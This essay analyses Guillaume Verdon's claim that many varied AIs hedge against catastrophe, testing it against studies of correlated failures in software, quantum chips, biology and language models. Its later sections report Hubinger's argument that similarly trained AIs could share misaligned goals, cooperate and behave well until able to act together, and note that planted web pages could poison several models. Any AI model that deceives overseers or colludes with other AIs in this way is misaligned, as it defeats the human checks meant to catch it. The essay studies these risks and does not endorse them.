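# Would many different AIs hedge against catastrophe? Guillaume Verdon's argument and the correlated-failure objection

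## What Verdon claims for a varied population of AIs

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist and the founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that treats rapid technological progress as the ethically best course for humanity. He argues that the world is safer with many different AI systems in many hands than with a few powerful ones under a few companies or governments, and he has described this as a way of hedging bets. A hedge works only if one bet pays off when another fails. Critics object that if today's AIs share architectures, training data and training methods, they may also share flaws, in which case having many of them protects against very little.

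Verdon trained in theoretical physics and quantum machine learning, worked on quantum computing at Google, and then co-founded Extropic, a chip start-up that raised about $14 million in seed funding, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. He ran the movement under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he announced it on Twitter in May 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. That month he talked for nearly three hours with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* is the best single source for his reasoning. Times such as 0:33 below are hours and minutes into that recording.

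### Variety, faults and markets

Verdon told Fridman (0:10) that e/acc began as a reaction against the suppression of variance in thought, in company management and in AI research. By variance he means variety in ideas, companies, products, cultures, governments or currencies. He claims that "maintaining variance ensures that the system is adaptive". In his account, competition then moves resources to whichever of these grow.

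Verdon and his pseudonymous co-founder had already drawn on biology to argue for variety. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) cites Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the statistical variance in fitness among its members. In a simplified version, suppose type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and grows at a constant rate fᵢ, so that the average growth rate is f̄ = Σ pᵢfᵢ. Each type's share changes at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), so the average changes at the rate df̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)², which is the variance of the growth rates. If half the population grows at 1% a year and half at 3%, the average starts at 2% and at first rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If everything grows at 2%, the average stays the same. The theorem describes how fast the average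 improves but sets no lower limit on the fitness of the worst member, which is a real gap when the subject is catastrophe.

In a Twitter conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in early 2023, Verdon granted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" along with more upside (typed record in diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). His example of the upside was Covid policy. He said US states tried different rules and converged on good ones, while China chose a single approach for the whole country. But if variety makes both better and worse outcomes possible, something else has to keep the bad ones small.

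One candidate is fault tolerance. At 0:33 in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Verdon said he wanted "fault tolerant progress" and explained it with quantum error correction, from his old field. Stray radiation can flip the bits of a quantum computer, so engineers spread each piece of information over many physical bits, and an error in any one of them leaves the information intact. Verdon wants control over AI spread out in the same way, because people waver and some of them sell out. If a few people control many nodes, corrupting those few corrupts the system. He pointed to the OpenAI board crisis a few weeks earlier, when, he said, a couple of board members had enough power to bring the organization down. The founding *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contain the same complaint about the "root nodes" of hierarchies. About an hour and a half into the interview he added, without applying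 the point to AI, that redundancy helps only if each component is good enough, because below that threshold extra components add more errors than they remove.

Spreading control would not help much if one holder could get far ahead of the rest. Fridman asked at 0:42 about a company that makes a big advance and keeps its methods secret. Verdon replied that he doubts a sudden takeoff and expects a long period of exponential growth instead. His priority is to keep capabilities nearly equal through open-source AI, models that anyone can download, run and modify. He argues that no market leader can take everything as long as the open models are only slightly behind the leading companies. He also wants every hacker and graduate student to have access, since he thinks of research as a search that covers more ground when more people take part.

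Verdon relies on the market to make the systems themselves reliable. He said at 0:36 that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, and that customers who are liable will not buy unreliable products. At 0:54 Fridman raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could end in human extinction. Verdon agreed that an evolutionary process is under way but thought that people are steering it, because companies keep running the AIs that are useful to us, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs. Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information, manipulation and bad faith. Verdon answered that this is why free speech and free information matter.

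A commenter on the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* thought that the two camps' whole disagreement is about whether markets align AI by themselves. That seems close to right for this part of the argument. Variety matters here because buyers need alternatives to choose from. But buyers can drop a bad product only after they have noticed its failure and survived it, so market selection is a poor safeguard against a very large first failure.

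### The remark about hedging

Shortly before the remark, Fridman asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most tasks) could become the dictator, gathering power because it allocates resources better than we do. Verdon's reply, at 1:07, was about efficiency rather than the harm that worried Fridman. He said central control has never been the best arrangement. Even an AI chief executive would struggle to take in all the information from 10,000 direct reports, he argued, and nature and business have both ended up with layers of local control. He expects AI to break up into smaller subsystems that communicate with one another.

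Fridman tried again at 1:12, saying that Verdon was mostly describing human systems and that he hoped AGI had no failure mode of its own that humans lack. He also hoped that if a single company had a monopoly on AGI, another would spring up to compete with it. Verdon responded to the second point. He said that this was what had happened so far, and he listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral. In his view, no single company needs our full confidence, since "we're always hedging our bets at every level". He added, "Maintaining that dynamism is how we avoid tyranny", by which he meant very few people controlling the world's AI and using it to oppress everyone else.

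In that passage, Verdon is talking about bets on firms, and the risk he wants to guard against is that one of them, or the people who run it, turns out to be untrustworthy. He does not answer Fridman's question about failures specific to AI.

Verdon restated the case in July 2026 in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. Asked about tail risks, he again talked about hedging, this time in genes. He said that species carry genetic variance "because we're hedging our bets," since the environment can change and nobody knows in advance which variants will suit the new one. This is closer to a general hedge against unknown dangers than anything he had said to Fridman.

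Verdon also told Manifold that if each country merges its AI labs with the state, each will end up with a singleton AI, a single dominant system, and competition between singletons could lead to very large wars. With many decentralized AIs, he said, there would be no incentive for a clash on that scale. He mostly asserted this rather than arguing for it. He also repeated his point about fault tolerance, this time saying that a system with many cells instead of one head can withstand "decapitation attacks", because when one cell falls another outgrows it.

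Verdon said he used to favour pure decentralization but now thinks it should be balanced with some central direction, much as a central bank sets one number and leaves the rest to companies. He might eventually accept some regulation of AI, but he thinks it is best to have none for now.

### The argument in five premises

Verdon has not set all this out as a formal argument. Here are the steps in order, each with a note on how much of it is his.

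1. Concentrated control of AI is a single point of failure. Verdon states this outright, in 2022, 2023 and 2026.
2. When many people and firms hold AI, they hold many different systems. He predicts this and wants it, but often takes it for granted.
3. Different systems fail in different ways and on different occasions. He does not state this about AIs, and the argument needs it.
4. The sound systems contain the failing ones. He states this for rivalry between organizations and for human misuse of AI. The argument needs it for AIs that go wrong by themselves.
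5. So variety lowers the risk of catastrophe. He draws this conclusion for tyranny and for war between singletons.

Verdon's own statements give some support to the step from many holders of AI to many different AIs. In the 2023 conversation recorded by diyhpl.us, he argued that no one model can be best at everything, so a large variety of specialized models is better, and he predicted that companies would train their own on private data. In 2026 he described a future in which each person owns a personal AI that keeps learning. Such systems might well become different from one another. But decentralization alone does not make them differ, since a thousand firms can download the same open model and run it unchanged. Fridman raised a related concern at 0:30, when he worried that swarms of bots might repeat one another like the sheep in *Animal Farm* and said that you would want variance within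 the swarm. Verdon agreed, then moved on to how platforms might label bots.

Verdon says much less about whether different AIs would fail differently. The faults in his account of fault tolerance are mostly human ones, such as a board member going bad or a leader selling out. Such faults may affect one organization and not another, but he gives no reason in either interview to think that a flaw in one lab's model would be absent from another's.

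His case for containment is stronger. At 2:33 in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he said that every agent and organization acts in its own interest, and that competition should keep them all in check "at all times, at all scales". In 2026 he granted that people can use AI to cause chaos and said that the antidote is a better AI that hardens the systems under attack. When one of the documentary makers offered the phrase "a good guy with a good AI", Verdon said yes. He also assumes that capabilities stay nearly equal, so that defenders are not far weaker than attackers, and he argued at 2:25 that learning to control the physical world takes a lot of costly data, which slows down even a very clever machine. If the attacker is an AI that has gone wrong by itself, the defence also requires that the defending AIs have not gone wrong in the same way. Containment therefore depends on the claim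 that different AIs fail differently, the one step for which he gives no argument.

### Monopoly and AIs going wrong

People on both sides of this debate tend to merge two dangers. The first is monopoly, in which a company, a government or the two together gain sole control of AI and dominate everyone else. The second is that AI systems themselves go wrong, above all by becoming misaligned, which means pursuing aims that their makers and users did not intend. The Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin considers both dangers. His rival programme, d/acc, calls for more careful acceleration to avoid both concentration of power and loss of control, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a summary of a debate between the two men.

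At 1:02 Verdon called the concentration of AI power in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks, and said we have historical data on what people do with such power. He considers this risk much more likely than scenarios whose probabilities, as he put it, come from the Terminator movie. He declined to estimate the chance that AI kills most people because, he said, the world is too chaotic for such estimates. On Manifold he described current AIs as stateless machines with little or no interest in their own survival. He allowed that developers could build them differently, and thought that people who threaten to bomb data centers would then make conflict more likely.

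Given those beliefs, it makes sense that he built his argument around the danger of monopoly and left the danger of misaligned AI to the market. But he does not argue that the same variety would also protect against misaligned AI, and readers who take that risk seriously will want to know whether it would. In 2023 he praised open-source models because they keep mutating, so that a method of control designed for one version fails on the next. That property would help people resist a would-be tyrant, but it would also hinder anyone trying to shut off a dangerous system.

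Suppose five rival firms each adapt the same base model, a large pretrained network that developers can turn into many products. No firm has a monopoly, and a customer who distrusts one can go to another, so the hedge Verdon described to Fridman is in place. But if the base model has a hidden flaw, all five products may have it.

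## When variety lowers risk, and when it does not

Five products built on one flawed base model are an extreme case. Most groups of AIs will share some flaws and not others. How much their flaws can overlap before variety stops lowering risk depends on whether one failure is enough to cause the harm or all the systems have to fail.

Two systems fail independently if knowing that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has, and their failures are positively correlated if it raises that probability. Statisticians measure this with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for systems that always fail together. If each system fails with probability p, then ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). The simplest source of correlation is a common cause, which is a single flaw or event that makes several systems fail at once, such as a false belief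 that every model learned from the same documents.

### Ten AIs and one shared flaw

Suppose ten AIs each have a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%.

Now suppose all ten AIs share a flaw that has a 2% chance of making them all fail that year. For a fair comparison, each AI's total chance of failing should stay at 5%, so its chance of failing independently has to drop to about 3.06% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.05). The chance that at least one fails is now 1 − 0.98 × 0.9694¹⁰, or about 28%.

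| | Independent failures | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A given AI fails | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of the ten fails | 40% | 28% |
| Six or more fail | about 1 in 360,000 | 2% |
| All ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 2% |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shared flaw makes it about 200 billion times more likely that all ten fail. But someone who tested only one of these AIs would notice no difference, because each still fails 5% of the time.

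In a redundant case, harm occurs only if all or most of the systems fail. For example, several AIs might each screen commands to a power grid, and any one of them could block a dangerous command. Verdon's containment claim is also about a redundant case. This kind of hedge is very strong if the systems fail independently, but even a small chance that one cause makes them all fail removes most of the protection.

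In a weakest-link case, one failing system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If one of ten AIs gives a terrorist a working recipe for a pathogen, it could do the damage even if the other nine behave well. Variety is no hedge here, and adding systems raises the risk. With a hundred independent AIs, the chance that at least one fails is 99.4%. A shared flaw lowers that chance slightly, to about 96%, because it bunches failures together and leaves more years with none. Making each system more reliable would reduce the risk far more.

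People also use several AIs to average out ordinary errors, as a bank might with ten economic forecasts. If the errors of N forecasts each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, compared with σ²/N for independent errors. So N correlated forecasts reduce variance only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.0. Adding more forecasts can't raise this above 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

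This effective number is a poor guide to catastrophes. In the shared-flaw example, the correlation between any two AIs is about 0.39, which would make the ten equivalent to 2.2 independent systems. The chance of losing all of them would then be 0.05 to the power of 2.2, a little over 0.1%, but the true figure is roughly fifteen times higher. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) similarly questions whether a single correlation coefficient can capture how programs fail together, since the chance of a joint failure probably varies from one input to the next.

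### Why separately built programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. Its proponents hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. The technique was expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has recently revived experiments with it.

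Their model starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let the difficulty of an input, θ(x), be the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on input x. Pick two of these programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But inputs arrive at random, and the average of θ² is larger than the square of the average by exactly the variance:

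P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Suppose 90% of inputs each cause 1% of programs to fail, and the remaining 10% each cause 41% to fail. The mean failure rate is 5%, so if two randomly chosen programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs. In the model, both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 5% to about a third. This happens even if the programs share no code and their programmers have no contact. Failures would be independent only if every input were equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

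More versions still help in this example, but far less than they would if failures were independent. The chance that ten programs all fail on the same input is about 1 in 75,000, instead of 1 in 10 trillion. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case they considered realistic for software, with decisions by majority vote. Five versions failed about 100 times less often than one, compared with more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the 5 needed with independent failures.

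Adding programs can even make a majority vote less reliable. If some inputs would make 60% of all programs fail, the vote on those inputs is more likely to be wrong the more programs take part. Eckhardt and Lee thought it was perhaps highly unlikely that voting would be worse overall than using a single program.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports one of the best-known tests of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. The versions were very reliable.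 Six never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision these programs used. Other programmers checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Programs from both universities contained shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

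Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. The original conclusion was fairly narrow. The programs were small, most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and Knight and Leveson said explicitly that their result did not mean the technique never works. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that trios of these versions, deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times more reliable than single versions. Some trios, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that versions fail independently, but it also somewhat supports Verdon's intuition that several separately built systems are usually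 better than one.

### Making systems differ on purpose

If people who work in similar ways stumble over the same inputs, one remedy is to make them work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For one program from method A and one from method B, the formula becomes:

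P(both fail) = (mean difficulty under A × mean difficulty under B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be under independence. Suppose that on each input in one half of all inputs, 9% of method A's programs and 1% of method B's fail, and that these rates are reversed for the other half. Both methods then have an average failure rate of 5%. Two programs from method A fail together 0.41% of the time, but a program from A and a program from B fail together only 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.25% if failures were independent.

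That result favors variety, but it is hard to use because Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They also warn that method B might be so much less reliable than method A that two programs built with A would be safer than one of each. But if the methods are equally reliable on average and harm requires both programs to fail, a real difference in which inputs are difficult for each method should help even when the correlation is positive.

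For AI systems, the equivalent of a method is a way of producing a model, including its data, architecture and training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to one AI that writes code and another that checks it. Even when the two come from separate firms, a shared base model or shared data may lead the checker to miss the flaws the writer tends to produce. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a higher ratio would mean the two tend to fail together. The same measure would suit Verdon's containment claim, with a defending AI as the checker and a rogue AI as the writer.

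How different the systems need to be depends on where their errors come from. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the chance that k models all misjudge the same person, such as a loan applicant who tries several banks. If each model learns from its own independent sample of data and misjudges this applicant with probability q, all k do so with probability qᵏ, which shrinks very quickly as k grows. If they all learn from one dataset, the outcome depends on the kind of error. Some errors come from random choices during training, and a fresh training run may avoid them.

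Other errors come from the data, and repeated runs do little to fix them. A group that makes up 1% of the population will be missing from a random sample of 100 people about 37% of the time. Every model trained on such a sample may then reject qualified members of that group, however many banks there are. Better data helps here more than adding models, because in a sample of 500 people the chance that the group is missing falls below 1%.

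### Quantum error correction

Verdon's comparison with quantum error correction also depends on how often errors strike together. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, give the basic relation for one widely used scheme:

error rate of the protected information ∝ (p/p_threshold)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical qubits (quantum bits), and d measures the size of the code. If p is below the threshold, each increase in d divides the error rate of the encoded qubit again. On Google's chip, each increase of d by two cut that rate by a factor of 2.14.

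To find out where this stops, the Google team ran a simpler code at sizes up to 29. Errors fell exponentially up to a size of about 15, then more slowly, until the error rate levelled out at around one in 10 billion per cycle. The remaining errors came in bursts, about one an hour, and the worst bursts hit neighbourhoods of roughly 30 qubits at once. The team did not know the cause. In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) later found evidence that the cause was ionizing radiation, whose energy spreads across the chip as vibrations. This is awkward for the analogy, because radiation was Verdon's own example in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview.

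*Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024) concludes that the surface code can cope with correlated bursts of errors if they are rare, brief and not too strong. But *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) finds that in a related code, rare events above the threshold can destroy the protection altogether, however low the error rate is the rest of the time. An earlier Google chip had bursts every ten seconds or so and an error floor of about one in a million. Google credits redesigned components with removing that floor, which adding more qubits would not have done.

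Verdon's analogy has a deeper mismatch, too, because the qubits on a chip are near copies of one another rather than varied. They protect information because noise usually strikes them separately. Copies are a good defence against accidents of that kind but useless against a design fault, since, as Littlewood and colleagues observe, copying a component also copies its design faults. A board member who sells out is a bit like a stray particle, so the analogy works reasonably well for the control of AI companies. It gives Verdon little help with a flaw that training has built into a model, because that is a design fault.

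### Genes, droughts and Fisher's theorem

The comparison with genetic variety fits unknown dangers better. Biologists call strategies bet-hedging when they give up some average success for steadier results. A standard example is the store of dormant seeds in the soil, which *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* likens to an investor's diversified portfolio. If all of a desert plant's seeds sprouted at once, the plant would do best in a good year, but one drought could end its line.

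Suppose each seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a drought, a dormant seed survives either way, and the two kinds of year are equally common. A plant line whose seeds all sprout doubles on average each year, but it dies out in the first drought. A line that keeps half its seeds dormant multiplies by 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a drought. Its average is lower, at 1.5, but after one year of each kind it is 25% larger than when it started. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) includes this lower average in its definition of a bet-hedger. Verdon tends to present variety as good for both growth and safety, whereas in this example it makes the line safer but lowers its average growth.

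The hedge works because sprouted and dormant seeds respond differently to the same drought. If every seed sprouted, one drought could kill them all, however many there were. Correlation is therefore central to the theory. According to *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, the biologists Starrfelt and Kokko formalized bet-hedging as a trade-off between means, variances and correlations. The same article describes a model in which sharing resources works best between parties whose fortunes move in opposite directions. To hedge in this way, AIs would have to differ in how they respond to whatever goes wrong, and differences in style, price or ownership would not be enough.

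It also matters who benefits from the hedge. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) treats hedging as a strategy that serves a genotype's long-term growth. The genotype can benefit even though the seeds that sprouted before the drought die. Similarly, a varied population of AIs might survive a shock that is disastrous for the people living alongside it. For Verdon's purposes, the surviving systems would also have to protect those people, so the argument again depends on containment.

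The rate of improvement in Fisher's theorem does not show whether a population will survive. Suppose the earlier population with two growth rates also faces a 2% chance each year of an event that kills every member. The event affects both types alike, so as long as the population survives, the difference between their growth rates and the rate of improvement the theorem predicts stay the same. But the population now has only about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, and a wider spread of growth rates would not raise that chance.

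## The objection: do today's AIs fail together?

Critics of the idea that AIs will keep one another in check fear that every kind of AI could be misaligned at the same time, because building them all with the same flawed method might give them the same flaw.

### Why AIs might go wrong together

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in 2020. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running one, so whoever trains the first will be able to run many copies. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to license that system than to train their own. Those that do train their own, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on a rival's AI, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which may inherit its aims. Hubinger therefore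 expected advanced AIs to be either all aligned or all misaligned, to roughly the same degree. He thought this could happen even if progress was gradual and many organizations had AIs, which is the world Verdon hopes for.

If Hubinger is right, containment fails because there will be no aligned AIs to contain the misaligned ones. He also expected similar misaligned AIs to cooperate easily. They might behave well until they could all act at once, so neither researchers nor the customers Verdon relies on would see a small early failure they could learn from.

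Hubinger was not answering Verdon, who didn't launch e/acc until 2022. A commenter in a later online discussion used the same reasoning against people who expect good AIs to restrain bad ones, arguing that if we fail to align AIs, different ones will be misaligned for the same reason. Verdon's containment claim is a version of the general position both were criticizing.

The most doubtful step in the objection is from similar construction to similar aims. One early critic of Hubinger expected AIs to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a general model to particular tasks, and thought alignment would depend heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a task without changing its goals. He also thought that training tends to produce simple stand-ins for what the designers want, so AIs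 trained in similar ways should end up with similar misaligned goals. His prediction about licensing looks weaker today, because several companies have trained large models of their own. But the objection depends on AIs being built with similar methods, and these companies have used much the same ones.

### How AIs come to share flaws

One reason different AIs may fail together is that they share an architecture. Most leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that makes some patterns easy to learn and others hard, so two of them may fail on the same inputs. Models built from the same base model are more closely linked because they also start from the same learned settings. Ghanem says this shared origin leads to nearly identical errors and lets inputs crafted to fool one model also fool the others.

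Training data is another source of shared failures. Developers all draw on the public internet, so their models can learn the same falsehoods and bad habits. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs had security holes, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. An attacker could also plant a flaw in several companies' models by doctoring a few web pages that end up in their training sets. Ghanem points out that switching suppliers does little to help, because they usually train on the same data.

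Companies also use similar training methods. After initial training, they commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train it to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. If raters at every company reward answers that sound confident, all the models will learn to sound confident. Companies may also use the same safety tests, so they can all miss the same fault. And some developers train a new model on an older one's outputs, so the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes along with its skills.

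### How often models give the same wrong answer

Researchers have begun to measure how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

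Models with a common origin agreed more often. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture about 8. One pair on the smaller leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Using both as a hedge would have been, for practical purposes, the same as using one. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

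More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. By the estimates for the smaller leaderboard, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed, instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues suggest that different networks may be developing similar internal representations. Some of the agreement probably arises because better models no longer make careless mistakes, and many of the questions they still miss may have a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. That is less alarming, but a wrong option that misleads all the best models is still a common cause of failure.

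The agreement rate measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Such matches matter whenever one AI checks another, because a shared mistake looks like confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. An AI that watches for rogue AIs could have the same blind spot.

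Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt nearly every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They then scored the pair's shared failures on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

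Tieman and Markou measured variety separately, by compressing pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with many patterns in common compress well together, and they corrected for the mix of characters each model uses. The least varied pairs had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, and the most varied had 0.086. Variety in the answers' meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends of the range. So variety in text patterns went with about half as much shared failure, which is encouraging for Verdon's argument, though even the most varied pairs failed together more than chance would predict. The adjustment for chance may also understate the problem, because it counts models' tendency to choose a popular wrong answer as part of chance. If every model tends to choose the same wrong answer, a group of them would still fail together.

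Different failure rates aren't evidence that models fail independently, though people sometimes treat them that way. In the fall of 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that some leading models guess far more often than others when they don't know a fact. This means some models are more cautious, but not that they go wrong on different questions. Suppose one model fails on 10 of 100 questions and another on 50. If they failed independently, they would both fail on about 5. But all 10 of the better model's failures could be among the other's 50, and then the weaker model would never be right when the better one was wrong.

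### A forecasting result that is easy to misread

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports much higher correlations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise. The paper suggests shared data, similar human-feedback training and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't test them.

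The trouble is that both models' errors contain the same outcome. When the answer turns out to be yes, every forecaster who said less than 100% has a negative error, whatever their reasons. Imagine two people who ignore the questions and draw each probability at random between 0 and 1. If half the questions resolve as yes, the variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each person's forecasts is 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then:

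ρ = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would therefore match the figure for these models. Real forecasters are not random, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline either, but it shows that the raw figure means little on its own. Spiro compares the models' figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, but does not give the figure for individual people on the same questions.

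Another of Spiro's results is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their bias also varied by topic much as Metaculus forecasters' bias did before ChatGPT came out. This is consistent with models learning human biases from human writing, but with only five topics the match could be luck.

### Programs written by AI

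Software gives a cleaner test, because researchers can run every program on the same inputs and see which ones fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI programmers. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

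Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry. Each program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in tools from several companies, but none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed.

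Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in every possible group of three. Average failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The trios that did fail did so on about 416 inputs each on average, and none failed on more than 419. Those figures are what one would expect if about 18 of the 48 programs shared a mistake that shows up on the same 419 inputs, because a trio with two or more such programs would get all of those inputs wrong. Voting protected very well against faults peculiar to one program, even a program that had failed more than 10,000 times alone, but it protected against the shared mistake only when at least two of the three programs lacked it.

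Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models and five languages. After they discarded programs that failed basic checks, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, the share fell to 24%, so mixing models nearly doubled it. Single-model groups were still right more often, 94% of the time, probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that survived the checks. Five copies of an excellent model might therefore do better than five different mediocre ones.

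Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On these, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants variety mainly as protection in extreme conditions.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice exams, where there are only a few to pick from. Nogueira and colleagues studied programs, which can go wrong in many more ways, and counted failures on the same test, whatever the wrong output was. Neither team tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the strongest AIs' failures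 are becoming more or less alike.

### Misaligned conduct

Giving a wrong answer is a different kind of failure from acting on misaligned aims. A misaligned AI may get its facts right and write good code, but use those abilities for something nobody asked for. Two models could share many factual errors and still behave quite differently when someone threatens to shut them down, so correlated exam errors are only indirect evidence about whether models share aims.

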